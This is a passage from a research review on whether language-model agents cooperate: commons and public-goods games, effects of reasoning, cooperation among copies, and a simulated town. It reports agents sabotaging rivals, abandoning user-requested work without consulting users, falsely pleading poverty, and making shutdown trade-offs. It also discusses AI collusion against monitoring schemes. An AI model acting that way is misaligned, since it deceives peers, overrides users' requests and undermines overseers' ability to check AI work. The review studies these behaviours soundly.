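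The researchers repeated the scenario with a pasture and a polluted river, and ran each model five times in each setting. GPT-4o did best, keeping the resource going for the full 12 months in 8 of its 15 runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 7 and GPT-4 Turbo with 6. Most of the other models exhausted the resource within two months on average. When the researchers asked models individually how much to take, none chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time. Models that were better at estimating what the others would take also kept the resource going longer.

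Even the best groups were easily disrupted. When a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the survival rate fell from 53% to 33%.

More recent models still struggle when the margin for error is small. Rehm (*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, 2026) tested eight of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a fishery where each of five agents needs 7 units per round to stay in the game. In one version, the lake could sustainably yield 50 units per round, well above the 35 the agents needed together. At least one agent was still fishing after 12 rounds in 72.5% of runs, and nobody had starved in 52.5%. In another version, the yield gradually fell from 50 to 32.5. The agents could have covered the shortfall by saving in the early rounds, but the share of runs without starvation dropped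 to 5%.

These results aren't directly comparable with those from 2024, because the rules differ and most of the eight models were their developers' smaller ones. But in the *OpenSocialJax* experiment described earlier, teams of the stronger models Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol also exhausted their orchard, though they couldn't talk to each other and had to discover some of the rules.

Many conversations in GovSim ended with the agents explicitly agreeing on a catch limit. Without conversation, the four most successful models overused the resource by 22% more, so only part of their restraint was implicit collaboration.

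In *Shall We Team Up*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2024) looked for "spontaneous cooperation" among competitors in price setting, evacuation from a room and a guessing game, without suggesting that the agents should cooperate. In the guessing game, 24 GPT-4 agents each chose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever came closest to two-thirds of the average won $1. Across 15 runs, the agents' choices became more alike with each added round of discussion, up to three. Agents instructed to cooperate all chose the same number after one round, while agents given an uncooperative personality remained much further apart.

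This is weak evidence that the agents would cooperate against their self-interest. Every winner received a full dollar, so if all 24 agents chose 30, they all won $1. An agent that switched to 20 would have been the only winner but would still have received $1. The agents were nominally competing, but none could gain by choosing a different number from the rest, and they could openly agree on which number to choose.

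### Cooperation over generations

Players in the donor game have an incentive to defect. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) gave 12 agents 10 units each, told them to maximise their own final totals, and paired them at random for 12 rounds. In each pair, one agent could give up some of its units, and the other received twice that amount. No two agents met more than once, so the recipient could never return the favour. The only selfish reason to give was that later partners would see part of an agent's record.

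After each game, the six agents with the most units survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and the process continued for ten generations. Each model had five runs. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cooperation grew substantially in three runs. With GPT-4o, it declined slightly in all five. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, cooperation sometimes increased, but it then collapsed in several runs.

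Whether cooperation developed among Claude agents seemed to depend on how much the first generation gave. In the three successful runs, the first generation gave away 50% to 54% of its units on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the two failures. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that there is a threshold below which cooperation can't develop, but five runs are too few to establish one.

It is also unclear whether selection caused the improvement. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. If each model tends to rewrite strategies in a certain direction, cooperation could rise or fall even with randomly chosen survivors. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) addresses this possibility in a different game by adding a neutral condition for comparison. Vallinder and Hughes also point out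 that one model's training data may have included more about a particular game than another's.

### Does reasoning make models free-ride?

Two studies from 2025 found that reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before they answer, contributed less to public goods than models that answer directly. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) used a single-round game with four players and a doubled pot. The table shows how often each model contributed in 100 trials.

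| Developer | Direct answer | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 96 | o1: 20 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 100 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking: 2 |
| DeepSeek | V3: 23 | R1: 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 99 | The same model with extended thinking: 93 |

GPT-4o and o1 differ in more than reasoning, so the first row can't show that reasoning caused the drop. The Claude comparison is cleaner because it uses one model with its reasoning mode off or on, and the difference was small. Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o work through a series of steps, and its cooperation fell from 96% to 33% with 15 steps. But GPT-4o wrote the steps, and in one example the last was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", which largely determines whether it cooperates.

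A model earns the most in a single round by keeping its money, but free-riding lowered earnings in a longer game. When groups of four played ten rounds without knowing how long the game would last, groups of o1 agents cooperated only about 20% of the time. They earned an average of 740 points each, compared with 3,932 in groups of GPT-4o agents.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied a longer game with seven agents and 15 rounds. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens, decided how many to contribute, and chose whether to join a group whose members could reward and punish each other. The prompts didn't tell agents what to aim for. The four models that answered directly contributed 13.7 to 18.7 tokens on average, while o1-mini contributed 5.4.

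The o3-mini results in the same study complicate the title's claim. The model's average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at the low reasoning setting to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. The figure for the high setting comes from a single run, so the trend doesn't show that reasoning increases cooperation, but it is the opposite of what one would expect if reasoning itself caused free-riding.

Later results don't show a general effect of reasoning either. In Affonso's comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time and its thinking version 26.5%. Several of the most cooperative models in 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6, can reason at length. The low contributions in 2025 probably resulted more from how developers trained particular models than from reasoning itself.

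Reasoning can also help a group at the expense of some of its members. Rehm let five agents write and vote on binding laws in a version of the fishery that couldn't feed them all. With extended reasoning, the share of runs that lasted 12 rounds without starvation rose from 2.5% to 27.5%. In all eleven successful runs, the agents had reduced the size of the group, usually by voting to remove someone, which wouldn't be visible from the survival rate alone.

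### How much the wording matters

Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96 of 100 trials of Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma, but only 8.3% of the time in Affonso's. Li and Shirado's game had a single round, while Affonso's lasted ten and included hostile partners. The prompts were also worded differently, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of these differences. It is still larger than most differences between models within either study. A cooperation rate measured in one game with one prompt therefore can't be treated as a fixed trait of the model.

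Experiments that change only one sentence give clearer evidence. In GovSim, Piatti and colleagues added a reminder to the agents' memory that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. They based the reminder on the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. Average survival time rose by four months. But the reminder also gave the agents the sustainable limit, which many had been unable to work out, so the improvement may have come as much from knowing the limit as from moral reasoning.

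Rehm asked agents to vote on a fixed law that would remove one named member from the fishery, and added different notes to the ballot. Agents' support for their own removal ranged from 2.5% to 91%, depending on the note. The notes made little difference when fish were plentiful, but a very large difference when the lake couldn't feed everyone. Appeals to the community raised agents' support for their own removal much more than their support for removing others.

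Some results are less sensitive than this. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues changed the payoffs and turned the instructions into a story, Llama 3.3 70B still cooperated and o1-mini still defected. The pricing agents studied by Fish and colleagues are an intermediate case, because the wording changed only how much their prices rose.

### Agents with conflicting tasks

Agents in real software projects may come into conflict even when nobody describes the situation as a game. In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which three copies of a model worked on the same program. Each had four hours to rewrite it in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others were there. Anthropic ran the test 120 times with each of several Claude models.

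All the models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage each other's work while protecting their own. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce that all three agents accepted. In most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either one agent shut the others out or the conflict was never settled. In many of the truces, agents left written apologies, undid the damage and asked for a human to intervene.

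The truces were explicit agreements, but nobody had told the agents to make them. Anthropic notes that its Mythos models often shut out their rivals before making peace, and that more capable models can use force sooner, so the truces don't show a simple benefit of capability. Some Mythos 5 agents settled the conflict with a performance contest, and the losers abandoned the languages their users had requested without consulting them.

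In its other experiment, Anthropic asked the agents to cooperate. Groups of up to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a fantasy game, with a shared forum and code repository. Agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 edited the same files, but often made incompatible changes and then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, mainly because each kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files extensively and got most of their changes accepted. Giving the agents set roles or a chief executive made little difference, and every group produced a poor game.

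The Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents mostly avoided depending on each other, though their high acceptance rate alone would have made them look like good collaborators. Sonnet 5's result suggests that working together is a separate skill from working well alone. All these agents were Claude models, and Anthropic was testing its own products, so the experiments provide little evidence about how other developers' models would behave.

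### Would far more capable systems act together?

Some plans for controlling highly capable AI depend on the systems not cooperating with each other. For example, one system might check another's work and report attempts to deceive people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that such plans will fail once the systems are capable enough. He thinks they could coordinate by reasoning about each other's code, or about what that code is likely to be. A group of them could then behave like a single agent, and people couldn't take part because they can't reason reliably about such code.

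If each of two AI systems can tell that the other will cooperate only with a system that cooperates in return, both have a reason to cooperate, even in a single round. They would then be collaborating implicitly, without a shared history, a message or a threat. This requires each system to predict the other accurately and base its own choice on that prediction. The systems must also settle on the same joint plan out of many possible ones, and prefer it to the rewards that people offer for exposing it.

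Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology and for proposing that advanced AI take the form of many separate services, disagrees. In *Applying Superintelligence Without Collusion* (2022), he argues that collusion is fragile and depends on conditions that designers can change. Designers can use many systems that differ in design, training and information, restrict what these systems remember and say to each other, and reward some of them for finding faults in the others' work. A deception fails if even one participant exposes it. The argument holds only if designers keep control of these conditions and at least some of the systems respond to the rewards for finding faults.

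Current evidence gives Yudkowsky's position limited support. Weis and colleagues showed that learners can come to cooperate by inferring what kind of partner they face, and the GovSim models that were better at predicting others sustained their resource longer. But the learners needed many rounds of play, and the GovSim agents could talk. Gemini 3 Pro, a capable model, defected in the last round every time, even against copies of itself. The prompt described the opponent only as another player and gave the model no code to examine, so this isn't a fair test of Yudkowsky's claim. It does show that better strategic reasoning can lead to defection well before systems can verify each other's intentions.

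More of the evidence about current systems supports Drexler. Arslan and colleagues lowered prices by changing which sellers met, and Willis and colleagues found that cooperation collapsed in large groups. But the agents in these studies had no plan to deceive anyone, so they could not have tried to get around the restrictions. Removing every means of coordination may also be hard, because a market needs something like the public listings that Anthropic's sellers used to match prices.

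## Do agents cooperate more readily with copies of themselves?

Copies of the same program are the simplest case of the coordination Yudkowsky expects, since each already has the other's code. Many AI agents interact with others that run on the same model, and models from different developers often learn from similar data. Game theory usually assumes that players decide independently, which is doubtful for copies.

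### Reasoning from similarity

Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma once, with the payoffs used earlier, and the other player makes the same choice as the agent with probability *p*. Cooperating earns 3 if the other player also cooperates and 0 if it doesn't, for an average of 3*p*. Defecting earns 1 if the other player also defects and 5 if it doesn't, for an average of *p* + 5(1 − *p*), or 5 − 4*p*. Cooperating therefore earns more on average when *p* is above 5/7, or about 0.71. At *p* = 0.9, cooperating earns an average of 2.7 and defecting 1.4. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning superrationality.

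The threshold depends on what the other player does when it isn't copying the agent. The calculation above assumes that it does the opposite. If it defects instead, then defecting earns the agent 1, cooperating earns 3*p*, and the threshold falls to 1/3. For a partner that is "60% similar", the first calculation favors defecting and the second favors cooperating, and an agent that knows only the similarity figure can't tell which calculation to use.

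Both calculations are invalid under causal decision theory. An agent should count only the effects of its choice, and its choice doesn't affect what the copy does. Whatever the copy does, the agent earns more by defecting. The calculations are valid under evidential decision theory, where an agent should treat its own choice as evidence of what the copy will do.

Steven Brams and David Lewis pointed out in the 1970s that this dispute closely resembles Newcomb's problem. In that puzzle, a player can take only a closed box, or take both it and an open box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it expected the player to leave the open one. Taking both boxes always adds a thousand dollars, but people who take both usually find the closed box empty. Philosophers still disagree about what the player should do.

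One reply to the causal objection is that exact copies don't make two separate choices. A program with no random element returns the same move whenever it gets the same input, so one copy can't cooperate while the other defects. Functional decision theory, proposed by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has an agent choose as if it were setting every copy's output at once. This reply is weaker for agents that are only similar. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) points out that exact copies of a language-model agent would need the same model, numerical precision, surrounding software and instructions. Even then, they usually choose their words partly at random.

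*Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) avoids the dispute by treating the provider of a model as the player. If one provider advises both sides of a game, its instructions cause both moves, so even causal decision theory can recommend cooperation. In the paper's main example, one provider advises 90% of the players and a second advises the other 10%, and nobody knows which provider is advising an opponent. With the payoffs used here, the large provider does best by telling its clients to cooperate, because they mostly meet each other, and they average 2.7. The small provider tells its clients to defect, and they average 4.6 by exploiting the large provider's clients.

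### Programs that can recognise each other

Designers can also build cooperation between copies into the agents before the game begins. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) imagines two players who each submit a program that can read the other program's text. Both submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. The programs match, so both cooperate and each player earns 3. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects and the first player earns at most 1, so neither gains by changing programs. This works in a single round and doesn't require evidential reasoning, because changing one program causes the other to defect.

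Tennenholtz also proved a version of the folk theorem for such programs. They can support any achievable outcome that gives each player at least its floor, so the theorem again doesn't determine which outcome will occur. The programs are also fragile. If two designers write the same rule with different spacing, their programs don't match and both defect. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, study programs that run the opponent's program instead of comparing its text. These are more robust because they treat programs that behave alike the same.

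Agents can rarely read each other's code, but they may have some idea of how similar they are. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies games in which each agent receives a single number measuring how different the two agents' policies are. In the simplest example, each designer chooses a threshold, and the agent cooperates if its number is at or below that threshold. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent.

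If both designers choose a threshold of 1, both agents always cooperate and each earns 3. If both defected, each would earn 1, and if only one defected, it would earn 4 and the other 0. One designer might therefore lower its threshold to 0.9, hoping its agent will occasionally defect.

1. The gap between the thresholds is now 0.1, so both agents see a number between 0.1 and 1.1.
2. The agent with the lower threshold cooperates 80% of the time, which gains it 0.2 on average.
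3. The other agent cooperates only 90% of the time, which costs the first one 0.3.

The designer is worse off because making the agent less cooperative also made it less similar to its partner. As in Tennenholtz's game, the designers face an ordinary strategic choice, so they don't have to settle the dispute between the decision theories.

Learning agents had trouble finding this kind of cooperation. When Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on a more complex prisoner's dilemma, the networks generally ended in mutual defection in all 26 runs. An agent benefits from cooperating only with similar partners if its partner does the same, which a randomly initialised partner doesn't. The researchers then prepared each network by rewarding it for playing well against copies of itself and against random networks. After this, 26 of 28 pairs settled on partial cooperation, although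 they cooperated less than they had at the start.

### The Southampton team

Programs that can't read each other's code may still recognise each other by their moves. In 2004, researchers ran a new repeated prisoner's dilemma competition to mark the 20th anniversary of Axelrod's tournament. *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007) describes the approach of the winning team, from the University of Southampton. Unlike in the original tournament, moves sometimes went wrong at random, and researchers could enter more than one program. Rogers and colleagues consider the second change more important.

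The Southampton team entered 60 of the 223 programs. According to the news report *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma*, each of the team's programs opened with a known series of five to ten moves. If two of them recognised each other, one sacrificed its own score so that the other could win repeatedly. Team member Nick Jennings told the University of Southampton (2004) that the solution beat tit-for-tat.

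Only the top Southampton programs beat tit-for-tat. The average Southampton program scored less than tit-for-tat, according to *Tit for Tat*, a blog post from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP. When one program exploits another, the pair earns 5 + 0 = 5 points per round, compared with 3 + 3 = 6 if both cooperate. Sacrificing some programs' scores to raise others' still worked because the tournament rewarded the highest individual score rather than a team's total.

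The designers had arranged the signals and roles in advance, so this wasn't implicit collaboration. But it shows how much the list of entrants can matter. A Southampton program built to receive points would have had no special advantage if it had entered alone, and a program playing tit-for-tat lost its place in the ranking without changing how it played.

### Telling language models that they are similar

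Kundu and colleagues tested whether language models reason from similarity when they can't inspect or signal to their partner. They told nine models to maximise their own points in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, and gave them a percentage, from 0% to 100%, for how similar the other player's decision-making was to theirs. Each player got 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 3 and its partner got nothing.

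When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six of the nine always defected at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini never cooperated. In the examples the researchers examined, it tended to treat the other agent as a separate decision-maker, as causal decision theory recommends. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, its highest rate, but never at 100%. The researchers collected only ten answers for each model at each similarity level, so the general patterns are more reliable than the exact rates.

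Kundu and colleagues describe this reasoning with a concept they call similarity equilibrium. A shared strategy is a similarity equilibrium if no player would want to change it, assuming that each other player makes the same change with probability *b* and otherwise keeps the original strategy. When *b* is 0, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium in which everyone plays the same strategy. When *b* is 1, players choose the strategy that is best if everyone uses it. In the game above, a player who abandons mutual cooperation expects a payoff of *b* + 3(1 − *b*), which is less than the 2 from continuing to cooperate when *b* is above one half.

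The models responded to changes in the payoffs roughly as this theory predicts. When each player received 3 extra points if the other cooperated, the predicted threshold fell to 20%. With larger benefits of this kind, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 reached nearly full cooperation at similarity levels between 10% and 30%. In their reasoning, the models regularly discussed their own payoff but seldom the group's welfare. They seem to have cooperated because they expected to gain from it rather than out of concern for agents like themselves.

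The theory worked less well with three players. In a public goods game, each contributed unit returned half a unit to every player, so contributing was worthwhile if *b* was above one half, the same threshold as before. Yet DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42% of the time, and Claude Haiku stopped cooperating entirely. The payoffs don't explain this drop, so the models may have been worse at reasoning about two partners at once than about one.

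Many models also relied on poor evidence of similarity. Gemini and Claude Haiku responded to scores that supposedly came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly identified such scores as meaningless, but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. Anyone who can invent a score could exploit an agent that relies on it. Wording also affected cooperation. When the researchers described how different the players were instead of how similar, Gemma cooperated only if the difference was zero.

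Simply telling a model who its partner is has less predictable effects. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) had pairs of models play a 20-round public goods game, with each contributing up to 10 points per round. The researchers told some models that they were playing another AI agent and others that they were playing themselves, using the model's own name. The second claim was false in the two-player experiments, which paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3.

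In the first experiment, telling models that they were playing themselves changed contributions by up to about 4 points per round, but the direction depended on their other instructions. When both models were told to maximise their own payoff, GPT-4o gave 3.0 points more and Claude Sonnet 4 gave 3.3 more if told they faced themselves. When both were told to prioritise collective welfare, GPT-4o gave 2.3 points less and Claude Sonnet 4 gave 0.4 less. Perhaps a model told to be selfish predicts that a copy will return its contributions, while one told to be generous treats its partner's cooperation as less certain, but the models rarely discussed playing themselves.

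The effects were much smaller when the researchers reworded the prompts and stopped reminding models whom they were facing and asking for their reasoning. For the two models told to be selfish, the increases fell to 0.1 and 0.5 points.

In a third experiment, four copies of one model actually played together. When told this, Claude Sonnet 4 gave up to 2.5 points more per round if it was also instructed to value collective welfare, while Llama 4 gave less if instructed to be selfish. Only seven of the twelve comparisons were statistically significant. The new prompts also differed in more than the partner's name. They described playing "against" an unnamed AI but "with" a named model, and the word "with" could itself encourage cooperation.

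### Concern for others or expected return?

An agent may help a copy because it values the copy's success, expects something in return, or thinks the copy will pursue the same goals. In July 2026, separately run OpenAI agents helped one another without being asked, some to the detriment of their own task. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) argue that observing such behaviour can't reveal the motive, and they designed an experiment to distinguish between these three motives.

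Each model was told that it was one of many instances that earn credits by doing tasks. Every instance pays 10 credits per round for its computing, and the platform permanently shuts it down if its balance falls below zero. It can use leftover credits as money in later rounds. The model then chose between two packages of work for itself and another instance, which had no say.

| What is at stake | Option that favours the model | Option that favours the other instance |
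|---|---|---|
| Credits | A varying number of credits for itself | 40 credits for the other |
| The model's survival | 1 credit, just enough to keep it running | 10,000 credits for the other, while the model shuts down |
| The other's survival | 100 credits for itself, while the other shuts down | 1 credit for the other, just enough to keep it running |
| Tasks | More of the work it prefers | More preferred work for the other |

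The researchers chose tasks to suit each model's preferences. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, would give up credits to do data annotation instead of tutoring, while Claude Fable 5.1 preferred a mix of tasks.

Perrault and Wilder described the other instance in seven ways. Two of these, the model's "own continuation" and a "fork", had the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the same context, including the present choice. A third had the same weights but a different history, and a fourth differed in both. Of the other three, which all had different weights, one had similar goals, one had similar capabilities, and one had a habit of spending spare resources on video games.

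Several comparisons help separate concern for others from expected return. The basic setting hid the model's choice from the other instance, while another setting made all choices public, so generosity could earn the model a good reputation. If the model gave more in public, expected return probably played a part. A continuation and a fork differ only in name, so a model that gives only for expected return should treat them alike. The choice of tasks also helps separate the two motives, because preferred work is less useful for later goals than credits are.

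In another setting, the researchers told the model that it was in an evaluation used for training and that its reward would be averaged over many separate runs. This gives copies a reason to help each other whenever the recipient gains more than the giver loses. If every copy follows that rule, each will sometimes give and sometimes receive, and their average reward will rise. Models that reason this way would be applying the similarity argument to a rule for many situations rather than to a single move.

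GPT-5.6 Sol valued another instance's credits as highly as its own if that instance was a continuation, a fork or a model with similar goals, and less highly otherwise. It often let itself be shut down so that its continuation could have 10,000 credits, but almost never did so for a fork. It was also more willing to let its continuation be shut down in exchange for 100 credits than to let most other instances be shut down for the same amount. It behaved as if it and its continuation shared one account and it mattered little which of them survived.

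Perrault and Wilder interpret GPT-5.6 Sol's different treatment of a continuation and a fork as evidence that the model cares about instances close to itself. But if the model regards its continuation as its own future, sacrificing the current instance may be self-interest rather than altruism. Perrault and Wilder note that the boundary between self and other is unclear for AI agents. The model's expected return was the same in both cases, so the name did affect its choice.

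When choices were public, GPT-5.6 Sol gave away more credits and more of its preferred tasks, including to less similar models, which suggests that reputation mattered. Making choices public didn't make it more willing to shut down for another instance. When the prompt described averaged rewards, the model became much less generous and mostly tried to earn credits for itself, so it didn't use its similarity to other copies in the setting where that would have helped most.

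GLM 5.3 behaved similarly. It showed some concern for keeping every kind of instance running, about as much in private as in public. But when its choices were public, it gave less similar models more credits and preferred tasks than it did in private. It too became less cooperative when the prompt described averaged rewards.

Claude Fable 5.1 was generous to almost every agent, whether or not it was a copy. It valued others' credits as highly as its own, gave up preferred work, let itself be shut down to keep another instance running, and refused to let the other shut down for its own gain. The main exception was that Claude was more willing to let an instance shut down if it had spent its resources on video games. Making choices public had little effect, so Perrault and Wilder conclude that the model's cooperation mostly didn't depend on expected return. That conclusion is weaker where Claude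 already cooperated almost every time, because publicity could hardly have made it more generous. The video-game case is more informative because Claude had room to treat that instance better, and publicity didn't lead it to do so.

With averaged rewards, Claude began to value credits going to a continuation or fork of itself more than credits going to other models. It also became more willing to let copies, or models with similar goals, shut down if this raised the number of credits. Only Claude appeared to use the similarity argument here, and only after the prompt had explained how its reward would be calculated.

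Asking the models for their reasons wouldn't have been enough, because GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning summaries often left out the motives that its choices suggested, and even GLM 5.3's full reasoning sometimes did. The models may also have been acting as they thought the researchers wanted. GLM mentioned being in a test or simulation in 19% of the sampled answers in the basic setting, compared with 4% for Claude, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 4 of 400 answers across all settings. Perrault and Wilder warn that small changes to the scenario can greatly alter what current models do, so the results are more useful for learning how to study the models' motives than for predicting how they would treat copies elsewhere.

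### When copies fail together

Copies of an agent are likely to choose the same action, but not necessarily a good one. In an Anthropic experiment with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents could talk to each other, yet they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. An agent that expected the others to match its choice would have had a reason to keep cooperating. Anthropic doesn't say whether the agents defected in the last round, when defection would be less surprising.

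Many tasks also require agents to do different things. The 18 Anthropic agents that picked the same branch name, mentioned earlier, needed different names to keep their work apart. In a Cleanup world, some agents have to clean while others gather apples. Copies can use the similarity argument to help find the best action for everyone to take at once, but not to divide the work. They can divide it only if something distinguishes them, such as their location, their history or a random choice.

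Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs through a shared queue on a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents began running programs that requested access 30 times per second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted only 117 jobs. Frequent requests were a sensible way for an agent to get ahead of less persistent users, but they were useless once every agent had found the same strategy.

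Anthropic expects agents in real use to behave less uniformly, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models. This should make simultaneous failures less common, but would also give agents less reason to expect others to cooperate when they do.

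## What happens when different models, or models and people, share one world?

Agents that share a world will often run on different models, so they can't assume the others reason as they do. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) built a simulated town to see how groups of agents behave over a long period. They ran five copies of the town for fifteen days, each with ten language-model agents and the same roles, rules and starting conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran all ten agents in one copy, Gemini 3 Flash in another, Grok 4.1 Fast in a third and GPT-5-mini in a fourth. The fifth mixed all four models.

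### Life in Emergence World

The town has more than 40 places, including a library, a police station and a town hall, and it receives real weather and news. Agents act by calling tools that let them do things such as walk somewhere, speak to a neighbour or publish a blog post. Many tools work only in a particular place. Each agent has a name, a memory that lasts for the whole run, and a role such as conflict mediator or resource strategist.

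An agent constantly loses energy and dies if it runs out. Recharging costs credits, and each agent starts with three. To earn more, agents describe their recent achievements at a regular meeting, where the others vote on who deserves a grant. They can also give each other credits or steal them. An agent's survival therefore depends partly on what the others think of it, although nobody tells the agents to keep each other alive. They can talk freely, so only part of their cooperation is implicit.

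Any agent can propose a law, a new tool or the removal of another agent. A proposal passes when 70% of all agents support it. The proposer counts as a supporter, so in a town of ten a proposal needs six more votes.

The table combines results from the paper and from Emergence AI's own post, *EMERGENCE WORLD*. A crime is a successful punch, theft or act of arson.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Votes |
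|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | A moderate number, 55% to 85% in favour |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead in about four days) | 183 | Few, mostly in favour |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within seven days) | 2 | None |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | More than any other town, close to 55% in favour |

The paper's breakdown of the mixed town by agent adds up to 237 crimes, not 352, and neither source explains the difference.

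The number of crimes is a poor guide to how well the agents collaborated. The Gemini agents attacked each other throughout the run, yet all ten survived, and they gave each other more credits than the Claude agents did (1.40 per agent per day versus 0.81). The GPT-5-mini agents were nearly peaceful but died because they didn't do what they needed to survive.

The Claude agents passed many laws, including a tax on inactive agents and a rule that public claims must be testable. Emergence AI interprets the 98% approval rate as a rubber stamp, but the voting rule may explain some of it. A proposal passed automatically once it had six supporters besides its proposer, and agents cast an average of 5.7 votes per proposal (332 votes on 58 proposals). Many proposals probably passed before the last few agents had voted, so some opponents may never have had the chance to vote no.

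The Claude agents also deceived each other, which the crime count doesn't capture. In 18 cases, an agent told a neighbour it had no credits left and was about to shut down, while the town's records showed it still had some. The researchers confirmed seven such cases in the mixed town, four in the Grok town and three in the Gemini town. They counted a plea to five neighbours as five cases, so the Claude total comes from only a handful of episodes. Agents may also be more likely to make false pleas in a town where neighbours usually help.

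### Does an agent's conduct depend on its neighbours?

In the mixed town, one Claude agent committed crimes, which no Claude agent did in the all-Claude town. Kade, the risk researcher, had committed none in 1,826 actions there. In the mixed town, a Gemini agent called Flora burned down Kade's home and the public library twice each. On day 10, Kade threatened Flora and then stole its credits twice. These were Kade's only offences in 4,122 actions, and the other Claude agent in the mixed town committed none.

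Kade acted only against the agent that had burned its home, much as a player using tit-for-tat would. This supports a narrower claim than the one in Emergence AI's post, which concludes that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers, a process the paper calls normative drift. An agent that had adopted its neighbours' norms would also have stolen from agents that had done it no harm. Kade might have retaliated in the all-Claude town too if somebody had set fires there, but nobody did. The three offences also belong to a single quarrel, so they are closer to one observation than to three.

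The other models' behaviour changed as well. The table shows offences as a percentage of all actions.

| Model | Among agents running on the same model | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

Grok's tenfold drop is the largest change, and Akkil and colleagues suggest that more peaceful neighbours restrained the Grok agents. But Grok also played different roles in the two towns. The prompt for the conflict mediator, Anchor, recommends "physical confrontations", and the prompt for the resource strategist, Flora, suggests destabilising rivals. In the all-Grok town, both characters were fighting within the first 90 minutes. In the mixed town, Gemini controlled both, while Grok controlled a scientist, an engineer and an intelligence specialist. Grok's average could therefore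 have fallen even if every character had behaved as it did in the all-Grok town.

Roles probably don't explain the whole drop. Blackbox, the intelligence specialist, ran on Grok in both towns. It threw the first punch in the all-Grok town but committed only nine offences in the mixed town's entire run.

Individual agents also differed greatly within the mixed town. Flora and another Gemini agent, Mira, committed 216 of the 237 offences in the paper's breakdown, so an average for Gemini in this town mostly reflects those two. The third Gemini agent, Anchor, committed three, despite a role that encouraged confrontation.

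The four single-model towns can't separate an agent's own tendencies from the effect of its neighbours, because replacing Claude with Grok in all ten agents changes both. If one agent starts a fight and the others retaliate, all of them will have high offence rates, even if most would have been peaceful among different neighbours. A cleaner test would put one Grok agent among nine Claude agents, and vice versa, keeping each character's role the same. Melting Pot's visitor tests, described earlier, use this approach with reinforcement-learning agents.

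Crime in the mixed town rose quickly and then levelled off. According to Emergence AI, this happened when seven of the agents died. Their deaths would be enough to explain the levelling off, though the paper mentions growing restraint as a possible reason.

Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and report that its general character was the same each time. However, their figures come from one representative run per town, and they don't give the range across runs or make statistical claims about which model behaves best. They chose cheaper models because the runs were long, so the developers' strongest models might have behaved differently.

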